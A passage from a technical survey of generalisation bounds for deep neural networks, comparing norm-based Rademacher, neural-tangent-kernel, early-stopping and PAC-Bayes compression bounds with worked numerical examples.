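Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura quote the parameter-count bound below from Harvey and colleagues (2017). Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) proved an early bound based on Frobenius norms. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) improved its dependence on depth. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) used the largest singular values instead. *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (Wei and Ma, 2019) replaced the product of norms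 with κ, the largest factor by which any stretch of layers amplifies a small disturbance on the training data. The last two rows contain the bounds based on effective degrees of freedom.

| Bound | Applies to | Leading terms |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | gap | L·m/√n |
| Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro | gap | 2ᴸ·R_Fᴸ/√n |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | gap | L^(3/2)·R₂^(L−1)·R_row/√n |
| Golowich and colleagues | gap | R_Fᴸ·min(√(L/n), n^(−1/4)) |
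| Wei and Ma | gap | (L^(9/2)·κ²·R_row + L^(7/2)·κ·R_abs)/√n |
| Suzuki | excess risk | A² + M²·L·m²/n |
| Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, α = 1, β = 2 | gap | L·m^(1/3)·√Q/√n + (L³·m·R₂^(L−1)/n)^(2/3) + L²·R_F²/(R₂²·√n) |

In Suzuki's bound, A is the approximation error, M bounds the networks' outputs, and m must be large enough for the layer's effective degrees of freedom. Q contains further norm and depth factors.

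The table omits constants, logarithms and confidence terms, which can be large. For n = 50,000, the log³ n under the square root in Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura's first term multiplies that term by 36. The row for Wei and Ma uses the simplified version of their theorem, which includes only the largest amplification factor, and assumes that each hidden layer's output has norm at most 1. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura's comparison of bounds gives Wei and Ma's result a depth factor of only L^(3/2), omitting the further factors of L³ and L² in the simplified theorem.

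### Why the layer norms multiply

The product of norms comes from removing one layer at a time. Let h range over the networks formed by the first L − 1 weight layers. The output of the full network is W_L ρ(h(x)), so its Rademacher complexity satisfies

E sup (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ W_L ρ(h(xᵢ)) ≤ R_F · E sup ‖(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(h(xᵢ))‖ ≤ 2R_F · E sup ‖(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ)‖.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second uses contraction to remove the activation. Repeating both steps for every layer leaves only the random sum of the inputs, which, divided by n, has average length at most 1/√n. The result is (2R_F)ᴸ/√n, the bound of Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro.

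The 2 appears because the expression inside the supremum is now a length, which behaves like an absolute value and so doubles the contraction constant. Golowich and colleagues note that this factor is generally unavoidable in a single step, so they change the quantity to which they apply the steps. Let Z be the sum Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ) for a network f. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

E sup Z ≤ (1/λ) log E sup exp(λZ).

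They now remove the layers inside the exponential. Each layer still costs a factor of two, because exp(|z|) is at most exp(z) + exp(−z) and the two terms have the same average bound. But after L layers the factor 2ᴸ is inside the logarithm, where it adds L log 2 instead of multiplying the bound. The total is at most

(L log 2)/λ + R_Fᴸ√n + λR_F^(2L)·n/2.

The second term bounds the average length of the random sum of inputs, and the third covers its fluctuations. Choosing the best λ and dividing by n gives

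R_Fᴸ(√(2L log 2) + 1)/√n.

For 20 layers, the factor in brackets is 6.3, whereas 2²⁰ is over a million. The product R_Fᴸ remains.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky derive a product differently, by replacing each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. As in Suzuki's approximation argument, each later layer can enlarge the resulting error, here by a factor of R₂. This argument also explains the factor L^(3/2). Keeping the total error fixed limits each layer's contribution to about 1/L of it. The logarithm of a layer's covering number grows as the inverse square of the error allowed, so it rises by a factor of L², and adding over L layers gives L³. The complexity bound contains the square root of this sum.

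R_row is at least as large as the largest singular value, so this bound is at least L^(3/2)/√n when the singular-value product is 1. With 50,000 examples, the bound is then vacuous for networks with more than about 37 layers, however simple their weight matrices are.

### Width hidden inside a norm

Most of the norm-based bounds don't contain m, but the norms in them often grow with m. A 500-by-500 rotation has R₂ = 1, R_F = 22 and R_row = 500. The rank-one matrix from the earlier example, whose entries all equal 1/500, has R₂ = 1, R_F = 1 and R_row = 22. The table below gives the leading terms for the two kinds of network with n = 50,000. For Wei and Ma's bound, κ is 1, and R_abs is about 8,900 for a typical rotation and 500 for the rank-one matrix.

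| Bound | Rotations, L = 3 | Rotations, L = 20 | Rank one, L = 3 | Rank one, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 6.7 | 45 | 6.7 | 45 |
| Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro | 400 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.04 | 4,700 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | 12 | 200 | 0.52 | 8.9 |
| Golowich and colleagues, √L version | 87 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Wei and Ma, simplified | 2,200 | 3 million | 120 | 150,000 |

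For rotations, counting parameters gives the smallest bound, although it is vacuous. For rank-one matrices, Golowich and colleagues' bound is by far the smallest and would remain useful for hundreds of layers. Trained weight matrices are usually somewhere between these extremes, so the ranking depends on the network.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2018) compare bounds for matrices of rank r whose largest singular value is 1 in *On Tighter Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound is then of order √(L³mr/n). Li and colleagues prove one of order √(Lmr/n), multiplied by a limit on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. This limit must hold for all the weights in the class, so one can't replace it with the value measured on the trained network.

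For convolutional networks with orthogonal filters, the bound does not depend on width. With filter size k, stride s, depth L and sample size n, its order is (k/s)^(L/2)·√(Lk²/n). When L = 20, n = 50,000 and k = s = 3, this is 0.06. Reducing the stride to 1 makes the first factor 3¹⁰ and raises the value to about 3,500. The bound therefore grows exponentially with depth whenever k > s, even though the second factor grows only as √L.

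### The depth cost in Suzuki's excess-risk bound

The excess-risk bound has such factors in both of its terms. Recall that the norm limit per layer rises from B for the true function f₀ to √c·B for Suzuki's finite network, where c = 4/(1 − δ), so it more than doubles. If no input coordinate exceeds D in absolute value, the resulting limit on the network's output is

M = (√c·B)ᴸ·D + a similar sum for the biases.

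With B = D = 1, ten layers and no biases, M is more than 1,024, so the M² in the estimation term is more than a million. Choosing δ = ½ gives c = 8 and raises M² above a billion. Reducing δ to 0.01 lowers M² to about 1.2 million but increases the required width by 57% for layers with 15 effective degrees of freedom.

A network with 20 inputs and nine hidden layers of ten units has 1,010 weights. If we ignore the unspecified constant and the noise variance, M²·(P/n)·log n falls below 1 only when n reaches about 25 billion. If M were 1, it would fall below 1 at about 9,200 examples.

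The simplified rates don't show this effect of depth because Suzuki treats M and (√c·B)ᴸ as constants when deriving them. This is valid when depth is fixed and n grows, but it means we can't use the rates to judge whether a 20-layer network needs more data than a 10-layer one.

A smaller B doesn't solve the problem. At B = ½ the limit per layer is close to 1, but without biases |f₀| is at most BᴸD, which is about 0.001 for ten layers, so there is almost nothing left to learn.

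The same inequality shows that |f₀| is at most 1 when B = D = 1, even though the class contains networks with outputs a thousand times larger. A better remedy is therefore to clip every network's output to between −1 and 1. This reduces M to 1 without increasing the approximation error, because clipping never moves an output further from f₀. The factor of a million therefore comes from how the theorem defines the class, not from the difficulty of learning f₀.

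Clipping leaves the approximation term unchanged. For ten layers with the same threshold λ in each hidden layer, A is at least 1,022√λ, so A² is over a million times λ. Keeping A² at 0.01 requires λ to be about 10⁻⁸. With eigenvalues j⁻², each layer then has about 16,000 effective degrees of freedom.

The logarithm in the estimation term also contains a factor that grows roughly like 2ᴸ. This factor has little effect on the bound because log(2ᴸ) is only about 0.7L. An exponential factor in front of the logarithm would matter much more, so it helps to check where such factors appear when reading a bound.

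### What remains after clipping

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura do clip the outputs, so M stays fixed as the network gets deeper. Their bound for the trained network still contains depth factors in Q, which is at least

[1,024·U₀·R_F²·max(1, R₂)ᴸ·exp((2√L − 1)/4)/min(1, R₂)^(2L)]^(2/β),

where U₀ is the constant in the assumption on the covariance eigenvalues. The exponential of √L is about 7.3 for 20 layers and 26.7 for 50. At β = 2, the bound contains the square root of the whole bracket, so this factor multiplies the first term by only 2.7 or 5.2. The constant 1,024 has a larger effect, contributing a factor of 32.

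The powers of R₂ can be much worse, multiplying the first term by 1,024 at 20 layers if R₂ = 2. They also increase the first term when R₂ is below 1, because the denominator then shrinks with depth. At R₂ = 0.9 and 20 layers, the first term is 8.2 times larger than at R₂ = 1. Smaller weights can't make the class more complex, so this increase is an artefact. We can avoid it by setting R₂ to 1, since a matrix with largest singular value 0.9 also satisfies that limit.

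Even with R₂ = 1, the polynomial factors are a serious obstacle. For 20 layers and 50,000 examples, the third term in the table is at least 1.8, because R_F can't be smaller than the largest singular value. If the weight matrices are 500 × 500 rotations, the term is 500 times that minimum.

### Measuring amplification on the data

The amplification measured on the training examples is usually much smaller than the product of the largest singular values. But the class must be fixed in advance, and a network that amplifies little on the training inputs may amplify strongly on other inputs.

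Wei and Ma solve this by changing the loss. For a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, they define

modified loss = 1 − (1 − ℓ) × (a product of soft indicators).

Each indicator depends on one measured quantity, such as the length of a hidden layer's output or the size of the Jacobian between two layers. It is 1 while the quantity is within its limit, then falls linearly to 0 at twice the limit. The modified loss is never smaller than the original loss. If each limit is the largest value of its quantity on the training set, the two losses are equal on every training example. A bound on the generalisation gap of the modified loss therefore also bounds that of the original loss.

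The modified loss is 1 wherever the network amplifies too much, so it has no steep regions there. Wei and Ma first tried checking only how strongly the final loss responds to each layer. This didn't work because the indicators also depend on the hidden layers and can change abruptly. Limiting the Jacobians between all pairs of layers controls the indicators as well. One can choose the limits after training by using the kind of union bound that Golowich and colleagues describe, over a list in which each limit is twice the previous one.

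This approach has several drawbacks. The Jacobians must change gradually with the inputs, so the activation must be smooth, which excludes ReLU. A version for ReLU networks also depends on the inverse of the inputs to the activations, and Wei and Ma report that this inverse is large in practice. The proof must cover the derivatives of the layers as well as the layers themselves, which introduces R_abs. Controlling all pairs of layers adds the higher powers of L.

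We can estimate when the exchange gives a smaller bound. Suppose each weight matrix is s times a typical 500-by-500 rotation. The Jacobian across a single matrix is the matrix itself, so κ is at least s. Take the favourable case in which κ equals s and no hidden layer's output is longer than 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the simplified bound is smaller than Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's if s exceeds about 2.9 with ten layers, 1.7 with 20 layers or 1.3 with 50 layers. With three layers it is never smaller. The full theorem uses a separate limit for each pair of layers, so its bound can be smaller than the simplified one.

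Wei and Ma also measured part of their bound on a 16-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. For each image, they multiplied the length of each block's output by the size of the Jacobian from that block to the network's output, then added the products and divided the sum by the margin. The largest values were far higher when they trained the network without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. This comparison doesn't show that the full bound is small.

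### Which depth factors are unavoidable

For a class defined only by limits on norms, no proof can remove the product over layers from the bound. ReLU satisfies ρ(z) − ρ(−z) = z, so two units can pass a number through a layer unchanged. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use this to show that deep ReLU networks include linear functions whose norm is of the same order as the product of the largest singular values. The complexity of the class is therefore at least of order R₂ᴸ/√n. (The printed theorem omits a factor of 1/n that their definition of complexity includes.) Wei and Ma's result is consistent with this, because the limits on the Jacobians exclude functions with large amplification on the data.

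Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound of order R_Fᴸ/√n for Frobenius norms, which matches their upper bound up to a factor of √L. If the class limits only the largest singular values, the lower bound is √m·R₂ᴸ/√n, which also grows with the width m. The width appears because a matrix whose largest singular value is 1 can have m singular values equal to 1, whereas a Frobenius norm of 1 requires their squares to sum to 1. However, for networks with more than one layer, their construction uses an activation that mixes coordinates, so it doesn't establish these lower bounds for ReLU.

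The factor 2ᴸ is clearly an artefact, since Golowich and colleagues remove it for the same class. Ledent, Alves and Lei's 2025 bound also avoids a constant raised to the power L. It is less clear whether √L is an artefact too. Golowich and colleagues give an example where it isn't needed, a network with one unit in each layer. This network computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit whose weight norm is the product of all the layer norms, so if that product is fixed, extra layers add no new functions.

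Another bound from the same paper, the n^(−1/4) entry in the table, has no explicit dependence on depth. It applies when the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most a constant times the product of their largest singular values. In a deep network, this forces at least one layer to be close to rank one. The layers above it receive essentially a single number, so the whole network behaves like a shallower network followed by a function of one variable. The result is mainly of theoretical interest because its rate is slower. With 50,000 examples and the paper's logarithmic factors included, it improves on the √L version only for networks with more than about 8,000 layers, ignoring constants.

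A recent result for a different norm leaves the same question open. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, limit the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit in a layer, and let K be the limit on the product of these sums over the layers. For d input coordinates between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most

K√(2(L + log d)/n).

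For ReLU networks with at least one hidden layer of two or more units, the complexity is also at least Ks/(2√2·√n), where s is the largest root-mean-square value of any input coordinate. This lower bound doesn't contain L. With 784 inputs and s = 1, the upper bound is 12 times the lower bound for three layers and 41 times for 100 layers. Any unresolved effect of depth at fixed K is therefore modest compared with the effect of K itself, which can grow exponentially as layers are added. For general smooth activations, Maiale and colleagues prove a lower bound that shrinks as 1/n, which leaves a much wider gap between the upper and lower bounds.

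All these lower bounds concern fixed classes, and bounds for the networks that gradient descent produces can depend on depth differently.

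## Taking the training procedure into account

The lower bounds in the previous section rely on extreme members of a norm-limited class, such as a linear function as steep as the norms allow. Training may never reach such functions, so a class containing only reachable functions could be much smaller. Since the class can't depend on the data, it must contain more than the trained network. The usual choice is a set that contains the whole training path with high probability.

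In linear regression, the length of training limits the set of functions that gradient descent can reach. Suppose inputs have length at most 1, labels lie between −1 and 1, and gradient descent starts at w = 0 and takes very small steps to reduce half the average squared error. This loss starts at ½ or less and can't fall below zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that the weight vector has length at most √(η/2) once the step sizes add up to η. The reachable functions therefore have Rademacher complexity at most √(η/(2n)), or 0.02 for η = 8 and n = 10,000. With no limit on the weights or the training time, the complexity is infinite.

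### The neural tangent kernel

A similar argument works for a network that is wide enough to behave like a linear model. Take a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r ρ(w_r·x),

where each output weight a_r is +1 or −1 and stays fixed, and training changes only the incoming weights w_r. Moving every w_r by about 1/√m changes each term by about 1/m, and m such changes can add up to a change of order 1 in the output. With m = 10,000, each w_r needs to move by only about 0.01. Few units then switch between active and inactive on any given input, so the output is almost linear in the weight changes:

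f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here θ contains all the trained weights, θ₀ contains their starting values, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights.

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a fixed feature vector for x. The inner product of two such vectors is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

For the two-layer network, K is x·x′ times the share of units active on both inputs. For two inputs of length 1 and a very wide network with random weights, K is ½ if the inputs are identical, about 0.17 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are 90 degrees apart.

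The prediction f_t of a very wide network after training time t then follows

df_t(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f_t(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This is gradient descent for kernel regression in the limit of small steps. We can therefore compute the network's N(λ) and critical radius r* from the eigenvalues of K, using the formulas for a kernel ball.

### A stopping time from the critical radius

If training continues for long enough, kernel regression also fits the noise in the labels. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, use local Rademacher complexity to decide when to stop. They assume that f₀ belongs to the kernel's unit ball. Their rule has five steps:

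1. Form the n-by-n matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n and compute its eigenvalues μ̂ⱼ.
2. Estimate the noise variance v.
3. Choose step sizes that never increase, are at most 1 and at most 1/μ̂₁, and have an infinite sum. Let η be the sum of the steps taken so far.
4. After each step, compute the local complexity at radius 1/√η, which is √((1/n) Σⱼ min(μ̂ⱼ, 1/η)).
5. Stop at the last step before this complexity exceeds 1/(2e√v·η), where e is 2.718.

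Squaring both sides of the last condition shows that training should stop just before

1/η < (4e²v/n) Σⱼ min(1, ημ̂ⱼ).

*Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018) writes the rule with the same sum but a different constant.

The two sides correspond to the error from signal not yet learned and the error from fitting label noise. Along a direction with eigenvalue μ and true coefficient w, gradient descent leaves at most a fraction e^(−ημ) of the coefficient unlearned. The resulting squared error is at most μw²e^(−2ημ) ≤ w²/(2eη), so the total over all directions is at most 1/(2eη). The learned fraction is at most min(1, ημ), so label noise adds at most (v/n) Σⱼ min(1, ημ̂ⱼ). This sum is between N(1/η) and 2N(1/η), so 1/η has the same role as the penalty λ in ridge regression.

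For sample eigenvalues j⁻², n = 10,000, v = 0.25 and a constant step size of 0.25, the bounds are:

| Steps | η | Error from unlearned coefficients | Noise error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| 314 | 78.5 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 | 0.0028 |
| 1,520 | 380 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

The total is smallest near 1,520 steps, but the rule stops after 314 because of the factor 4e², which is about 30.

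Raskutti and colleagues prove that, at the stopping time, the squared error on new inputs is at most a constant times r*². For eigenvalues that decay as j^(−β), this gives the same rate as kernel ridge regression. Each gradient step takes about n² operations, while solving a ridge problem takes about n³ for every value of λ. They also prove that stopping too late increases the error. If the eigenvalues decay no faster than j^(−β), the expected error is at least of order vη^(1/β)/n until this bound reaches a constant.

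Raskutti and colleagues tested the rule on the function |x − ½| − ½, with noise variance 1 and between 10 and 300 examples, repeating each setting 10,000 times. The error fell as n^(−2/3), as predicted for a kernel with β = 2. With more than 50 examples, the rule had a lower error than a method that held out half the data to choose the stopping time. They note that holding out data may be more robust if f₀ doesn't belong to the assumed function space.

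### Wide networks trained by gradient descent

These results apply to a network only if its predictions are close to those of kernel regression at all inputs simultaneously. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions*, note that most earlier proofs covered only one fixed input at a time. For deep ReLU networks of sufficient width m, they show that the largest difference between the two predictions over a bounded region is at most of order m^(−1/12)·√(log m). Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound requires a network 4,096 times as wide.

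The same paper finds the eigenvalue decay for more general inputs. Bietti and Bach's exponents apply to inputs spread evenly over a sphere, whereas the new result allows any bounded density on d-dimensional space that falls off fast enough at large distances. The proof appends a 1 to each input and rescales the result to length 1, which places it on part of a sphere in d + 1 dimensions. It then shows that restricting the kernel to part of the sphere leaves the decay exponent unchanged. For networks with biases, this gives

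β = (d + 1)/d

at every depth. If f₀ belongs to the kernel's function space, a network that stops at the right time has excess risk of order n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)), and no method can improve this exponent for the whole kernel ball. The exponent is 0.52 for ten inputs and 0.5003 for 784. The result doesn't cover images that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, because they have no density in the full space, and their eigenvalues might decay faster.

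The optimal stopping time depends on how smooth f₀ is. Li and colleagues show that choosing it with held-out data, from a list in which each time is a fixed multiple of the previous one, still achieves the same rate. If training never stops, the excess risk falls more slowly than any power of n when the labels are noisy and the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere of fixed dimension.

Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, train the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network with a constant step size and a stopping rule like the one above. The excess risk is then at most a constant times the squared critical radius, r*², and the number of steps is of order 1/r*². The theorem doesn't require the eigenvalues to follow a power law. Yang and Li describe it as free of distributional assumptions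 for bounded inputs, although their set-up also requires the inputs to have a density.

The width condition is far from practical. The theorem requires at least d^(5/2)/r*²⁵ hidden units, up to a constant. For ten inputs, β = 1.1 and n = 10,000, that is about 5 × 10²⁸ units. Some earlier results required at least n²⁴, or 10⁹⁶ units for the same n. Narrower networks may well behave the same way, but these theorems don't cover them.

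Yang and Li (2024), in *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, change the kernel by changing the training algorithm. Their preconditioned gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a matrix built from kernel values. For a chosen s ≥ 1, this in effect replaces every eigenvalue μ with μ^(s+2), and so β with (s + 2)β. They write each network along the training path as a function in the new kernel's ball plus a small remainder, and bound the local Rademacher complexity of the class of all such networks, which is a class of reachable functions of the kind described at the start of this section.

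For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in ten dimensions and s = 1, the exponent of the rate rises from 0.53 to 0.77, but the higher exponent applies only if f₀ is concentrated on the directions with large eigenvalues. For such functions, Li and colleagues obtain the same exponent using ordinary gradient descent with a suitable stopping time. Preconditioning improves on their result only by removing a factor of log²(12/δ), which is about 30 at 95% confidence.

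### Deep classifiers near their starting weights

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* constructs the class of reachable networks explicitly. It uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), with labels y = ±1, and fixes the output weights. Its main assumption is that the data are separable by the tangent kernel's features. This means that some direction W* in weight space, with total squared length 1, satisfies

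y·(W*·∇f(x; θ₀)) ≥ γ

for every training example, where γ > 0 is the margin.

The argument compares the training path with a reference network W̄, whose weights are θ₀ + (2 log T/γ)W*, where T is the number of steps. On every training example, W̄ has a margin of about 2 log T and therefore a loss of at most 1/T. If the step size is η₀, each step changes the squared distance from the current weights to W̄ by at most

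−η₀ × (current training loss) + 3η₀ × (training loss of W̄).

Over T steps, the second term adds at most 3η₀, so the whole path stays within about 2 log T/γ of W̄. For T = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, this is about 138. To make the class independent of the sample, the paper uses a slightly larger ball, whose radius depends on the expected loss of W̄ instead of its training loss. The direction W* must also be the same for every sample, since otherwise the centre of the ball would depend on the data.

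The complexity of this class is of order 1/(γ√n), ignoring logarithms and depth. Srebro and colleagues' theorem for smooth losses squares it, because the training loss is small. With the depth factors included, the expected loss, averaged over the training steps, is of order

L⁶/(nγ²),

where L is the number of trained weight layers. Four of the six powers of L come from the largest loss in the class, because a change in the weights can alter the output by a factor of order L². The other two come from the radius of the ball.

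An earlier bound for deep ReLU networks shrank only as 1/√n. Another, for networks with smooth activations, shrank as 1/n but grew exponentially with depth. The new bound replaces the exponential factor with L⁶, a clear improvement for very deep networks. But if the earlier factor were exactly e^L, L⁶ would be smaller only above 17 layers. With ten layers and γ = 0.1, the new bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds 100 million, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

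The required width is again extreme. The paper's comparison table lists a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, which is enough for the result on training loss, but the theorem on expected loss requires a further factor of n³d. For three layers, 784 inputs, n = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, the product is about 3 × 10³⁰. The experiments use two-layer networks with 128 hidden units, so they don't test the factor L⁶. The networks were trained on a noisy version of the exclusive-or problem, for which 1/γ is of order d. The test error was about 0.15d²/n, which agrees with the predicted dependence on n and d.

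### A penalty based on random signs

Some researchers have used these complexity measures to change training itself. The penalty that Yang and colleagues derived from a shrinking ball around the trained weights is simple to compute. For each batch of B images, the method draws random signs σᵢ and calculates

|(1/B) Σᵢ σᵢ mᵢ|,

where mᵢ is the margin by which the network prefers the correct class for image i. It averages this value over several draws and adds a multiple of the average to the training loss. The version for cross-entropy loss uses a separate sign for each incorrect class.

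This penalty probably does not measure local complexity. When the radius shrinks to zero, the ball contains a single function, whose Rademacher complexity is zero. The penalty is positive only because it takes the absolute value before averaging over the signs. For a large batch, it is about 0.8/√B times the root-mean-square margin, so it mainly discourages large margins. This could explain why, for the 18-layer residual network with cross-entropy loss, the test loss fell from 0.161 to 0.123 while the accuracy rose only slightly. A less confident network has a lower loss on the images it gets wrong.

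Yang and colleagues also tested the penalty on six networks found by an automated architecture search. They compared it with mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and their labels. The average accuracies below are calculated from their results for the individual networks:

| Method | Average of six networks | Majority vote of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.87% | 97.42% |
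| Penalty | 96.96% | 97.44% |
| Mixup | 97.35% | 97.89% |
| Both | 97.32% | 98.01% |

The penalty alone added about 0.1 percentage points on average, and mixup added about five times as much. All the experiments used CIFAR-10, so there is no evidence that the small gain carries over to other data.

### The complexity of an optimiser's updates

Rana and colleagues measure the complexity of the updates an optimiser can make, instead of the functions a network can compute. Their two main examples are stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient of a small batch, and Adam, which also rescales each coordinate using recent gradients. At a fixed point in training, let U be the set of updates available to the optimiser, and let ξᵢ be the gradient for example i minus the expected gradient. The algorithmically adjusted directional Rademacher complexity is

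E sup over u in U of |(1/B) Σᵢ σᵢ ξᵢ·u|.

By symmetrisation, the largest error of the batch gradient along any available update is, on average, at most twice this complexity. The bound still applies when the optimiser uses the same batch to choose its update. Combined with a limit on the curvature of the loss, it gives a lower bound on how much one step reduces the expected loss.

Effective degrees of freedom appear here too. Suppose that every update has length at most 1, and that the gradient noise ξ·u along every update has variance at most t. The complexity is then at most

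√(2t N(t)/B),

where N uses the eigenvalues of the covariance of the gradient noise. The derivation is the same as for the kernel's unit ball. With eigenvalues j⁻², t = 0.01 and B = 100, the bound is 0.055.

This result doesn't bound the generalisation gap. Its guarantee about expected loss requires a fresh batch at every step. If training draws batches from a fixed data set, as is usual, the theorem describes progress on the training loss instead.

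Rana and colleagues computed the complexity exactly for a regression problem with four possible data points and a network with three parameters. In six settings, each with 1,024 pairs of runs, the optimiser with the lower average complexity also had the lower average loss at 86.5% to 98.4% of training steps. But they had chosen settings where the two rankings agreed late in training in preliminary runs. The new runs confirm that the agreement is repeatable in those settings, but can't show how common it is.

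They also fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by training small additions to its frozen weights. Every ten steps, their method estimated how much an SGD update and an Adam update would reduce the loss, subtracted a penalty based on random signs, and chose the optimiser with the higher score. After 100 updates the loss was 1.087 nats per token, compared with 1.167 for Adam and 1.294 for SGD. The comparison has no uncertainty intervals, and each choice required at least 256 extra evaluations of the model on a text sequence. The experiment also lacks a version without the penalty, so the gain may come from testing both updates before choosing one rather than from the penalty.

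### When the features change

The tangent-kernel results hold only while a network's features barely change during training. The initial weights determine the kernel regardless of the labels, whereas useful networks appear to adapt their features to the task. In the VGG-19 network measured earlier, for example, the number of large eigenvalues near the output was close to the number of classes.

One response is to let the kernel change once and then analyse the new one. Yang (2025), in *Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning*, studies inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where f₀ is a polynomial of unknown degree k. The first layer of the network has a separate channel for each degree up to some maximum. A single gradient step on both layers identifies k with high probability, and the network then drops the channels above k. After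 that, only the output weights change, so training is kernel regression with the new kernel. The excess risk is of order dᵏ/n, the best possible rate for a kernel of that rank.

Choosing the right degree can make a large difference. For d = 20, the space of polynomials of degree at most two has dimension 230, while the space of those of degree at most four has dimension 10,395. With n = 10,000, the ratios of dimension to sample size are 0.023 and 1.04. But this network learns only the degree of f₀ and not which inputs f₀ depends on. A quadratic function of three known inputs has ten coefficients, yet Yang's kernel would still use all 230 dimensions. The network is also specially designed for this problem, so the result doesn't describe feature learning in standard architectures.

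Another response is to bound how far the weights can travel, without any kernel. Wang and Ma (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD*, use ReLU's scale invariance. In a network without biases, it implies that the inner product of a layer's weights with the gradient of the output equals the output itself. If labels lie between −1 and 1 and training reduces half the average squared error in very small steps, the squared Frobenius norm of every layer grows at a rate of at most

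2s(1 − s),

where s is the root-mean-square training error. Let C be the total of this quantity over the whole of training, and κ² the squared norm of each layer at the start. A norm-based Rademacher bound then limits the generalisation gap to the order of

(κ² + C)^(L/2)/√n,

apart from a confidence term and a constant that depends on the depth and the input dimension.

Faster training gives a smaller bound. If s falls as e^(−t), C is 1, and if it falls half as fast, C is 2. For κ² = 1, three layers and n = 10,000, the main term is 0.028 in the first case and 0.052 in the second. The features may change freely, but the bound still grows exponentially with depth. With 20 layers, the main term in the first case rises to 10.

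Wang and Ma report non-vacuous values in their experiments. In their theory, however, every layer starts with a squared norm of about κ², which they treat as a constant. A common initialisation for ReLU networks gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of incoming connections, so a 500-by-500 layer starts with a squared norm of about 1,000. If all three layers started with that norm, the main term would be at least 316. Their theorem for SGD also multiplies κ² + C by a factor that depends on the confidence level. For 90% confidence this factor is about 20, which makes the bound for three layers 89 times larger.

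## Testing whether the bound explains observed generalisation

A bound can be correct and still explain little about a trained network. Its value may be too large to be informative, or it may stay the same when the network's generalisation gap changes. Researchers have therefore compared the values of bounds with measured gaps, and have varied the labels, training-set size and training settings to see whether the two change together.

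### Non-vacuous bounds

The smallest published values for deep networks come from PAC-Bayes bounds. For a finite class, the usual bound contains log|F| because its proof gives every function the same share of the failure probability δ. PAC-Bayes replaces the equal shares with a prior P, a probability distribution over networks fixed before seeing the data. A network f then contributes log(1/P(f)) instead of log|F|, so the bound is smaller for networks that were likely in advance. If training returns a distribution Q over networks, McAllester's version states that with probability at least 1 − δ

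E_Q R(f) ≤ E_Q R̂(f) + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ) + 2)/(2n − 1)).

KL(Q‖P), the relative entropy, measures how far Q is from P. It equals log(1/P(f)) if Q always returns f.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, combine this bound with compression:

1. Train only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into changes to all the initial weights.
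2. Round each number to one of a few values, which training also chooses.
3. Encode the result, using shorter codes for more common values.
4. Give each network a prior probability that roughly halves with every extra bit of code.

With a code of l bits, KL is at most l log 2 + 2 log l. Their smallest MNIST network takes 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits, so with 60,000 training images the square-root term is 0.13. They use a tighter version of the inequality, and their bound on the error rate, including training errors, is 11.6%. The table gives their bounds at 95% confidence.

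| Data set | Error rate of random guessing | Bound, prior fixed in advance | Bound, prior from part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

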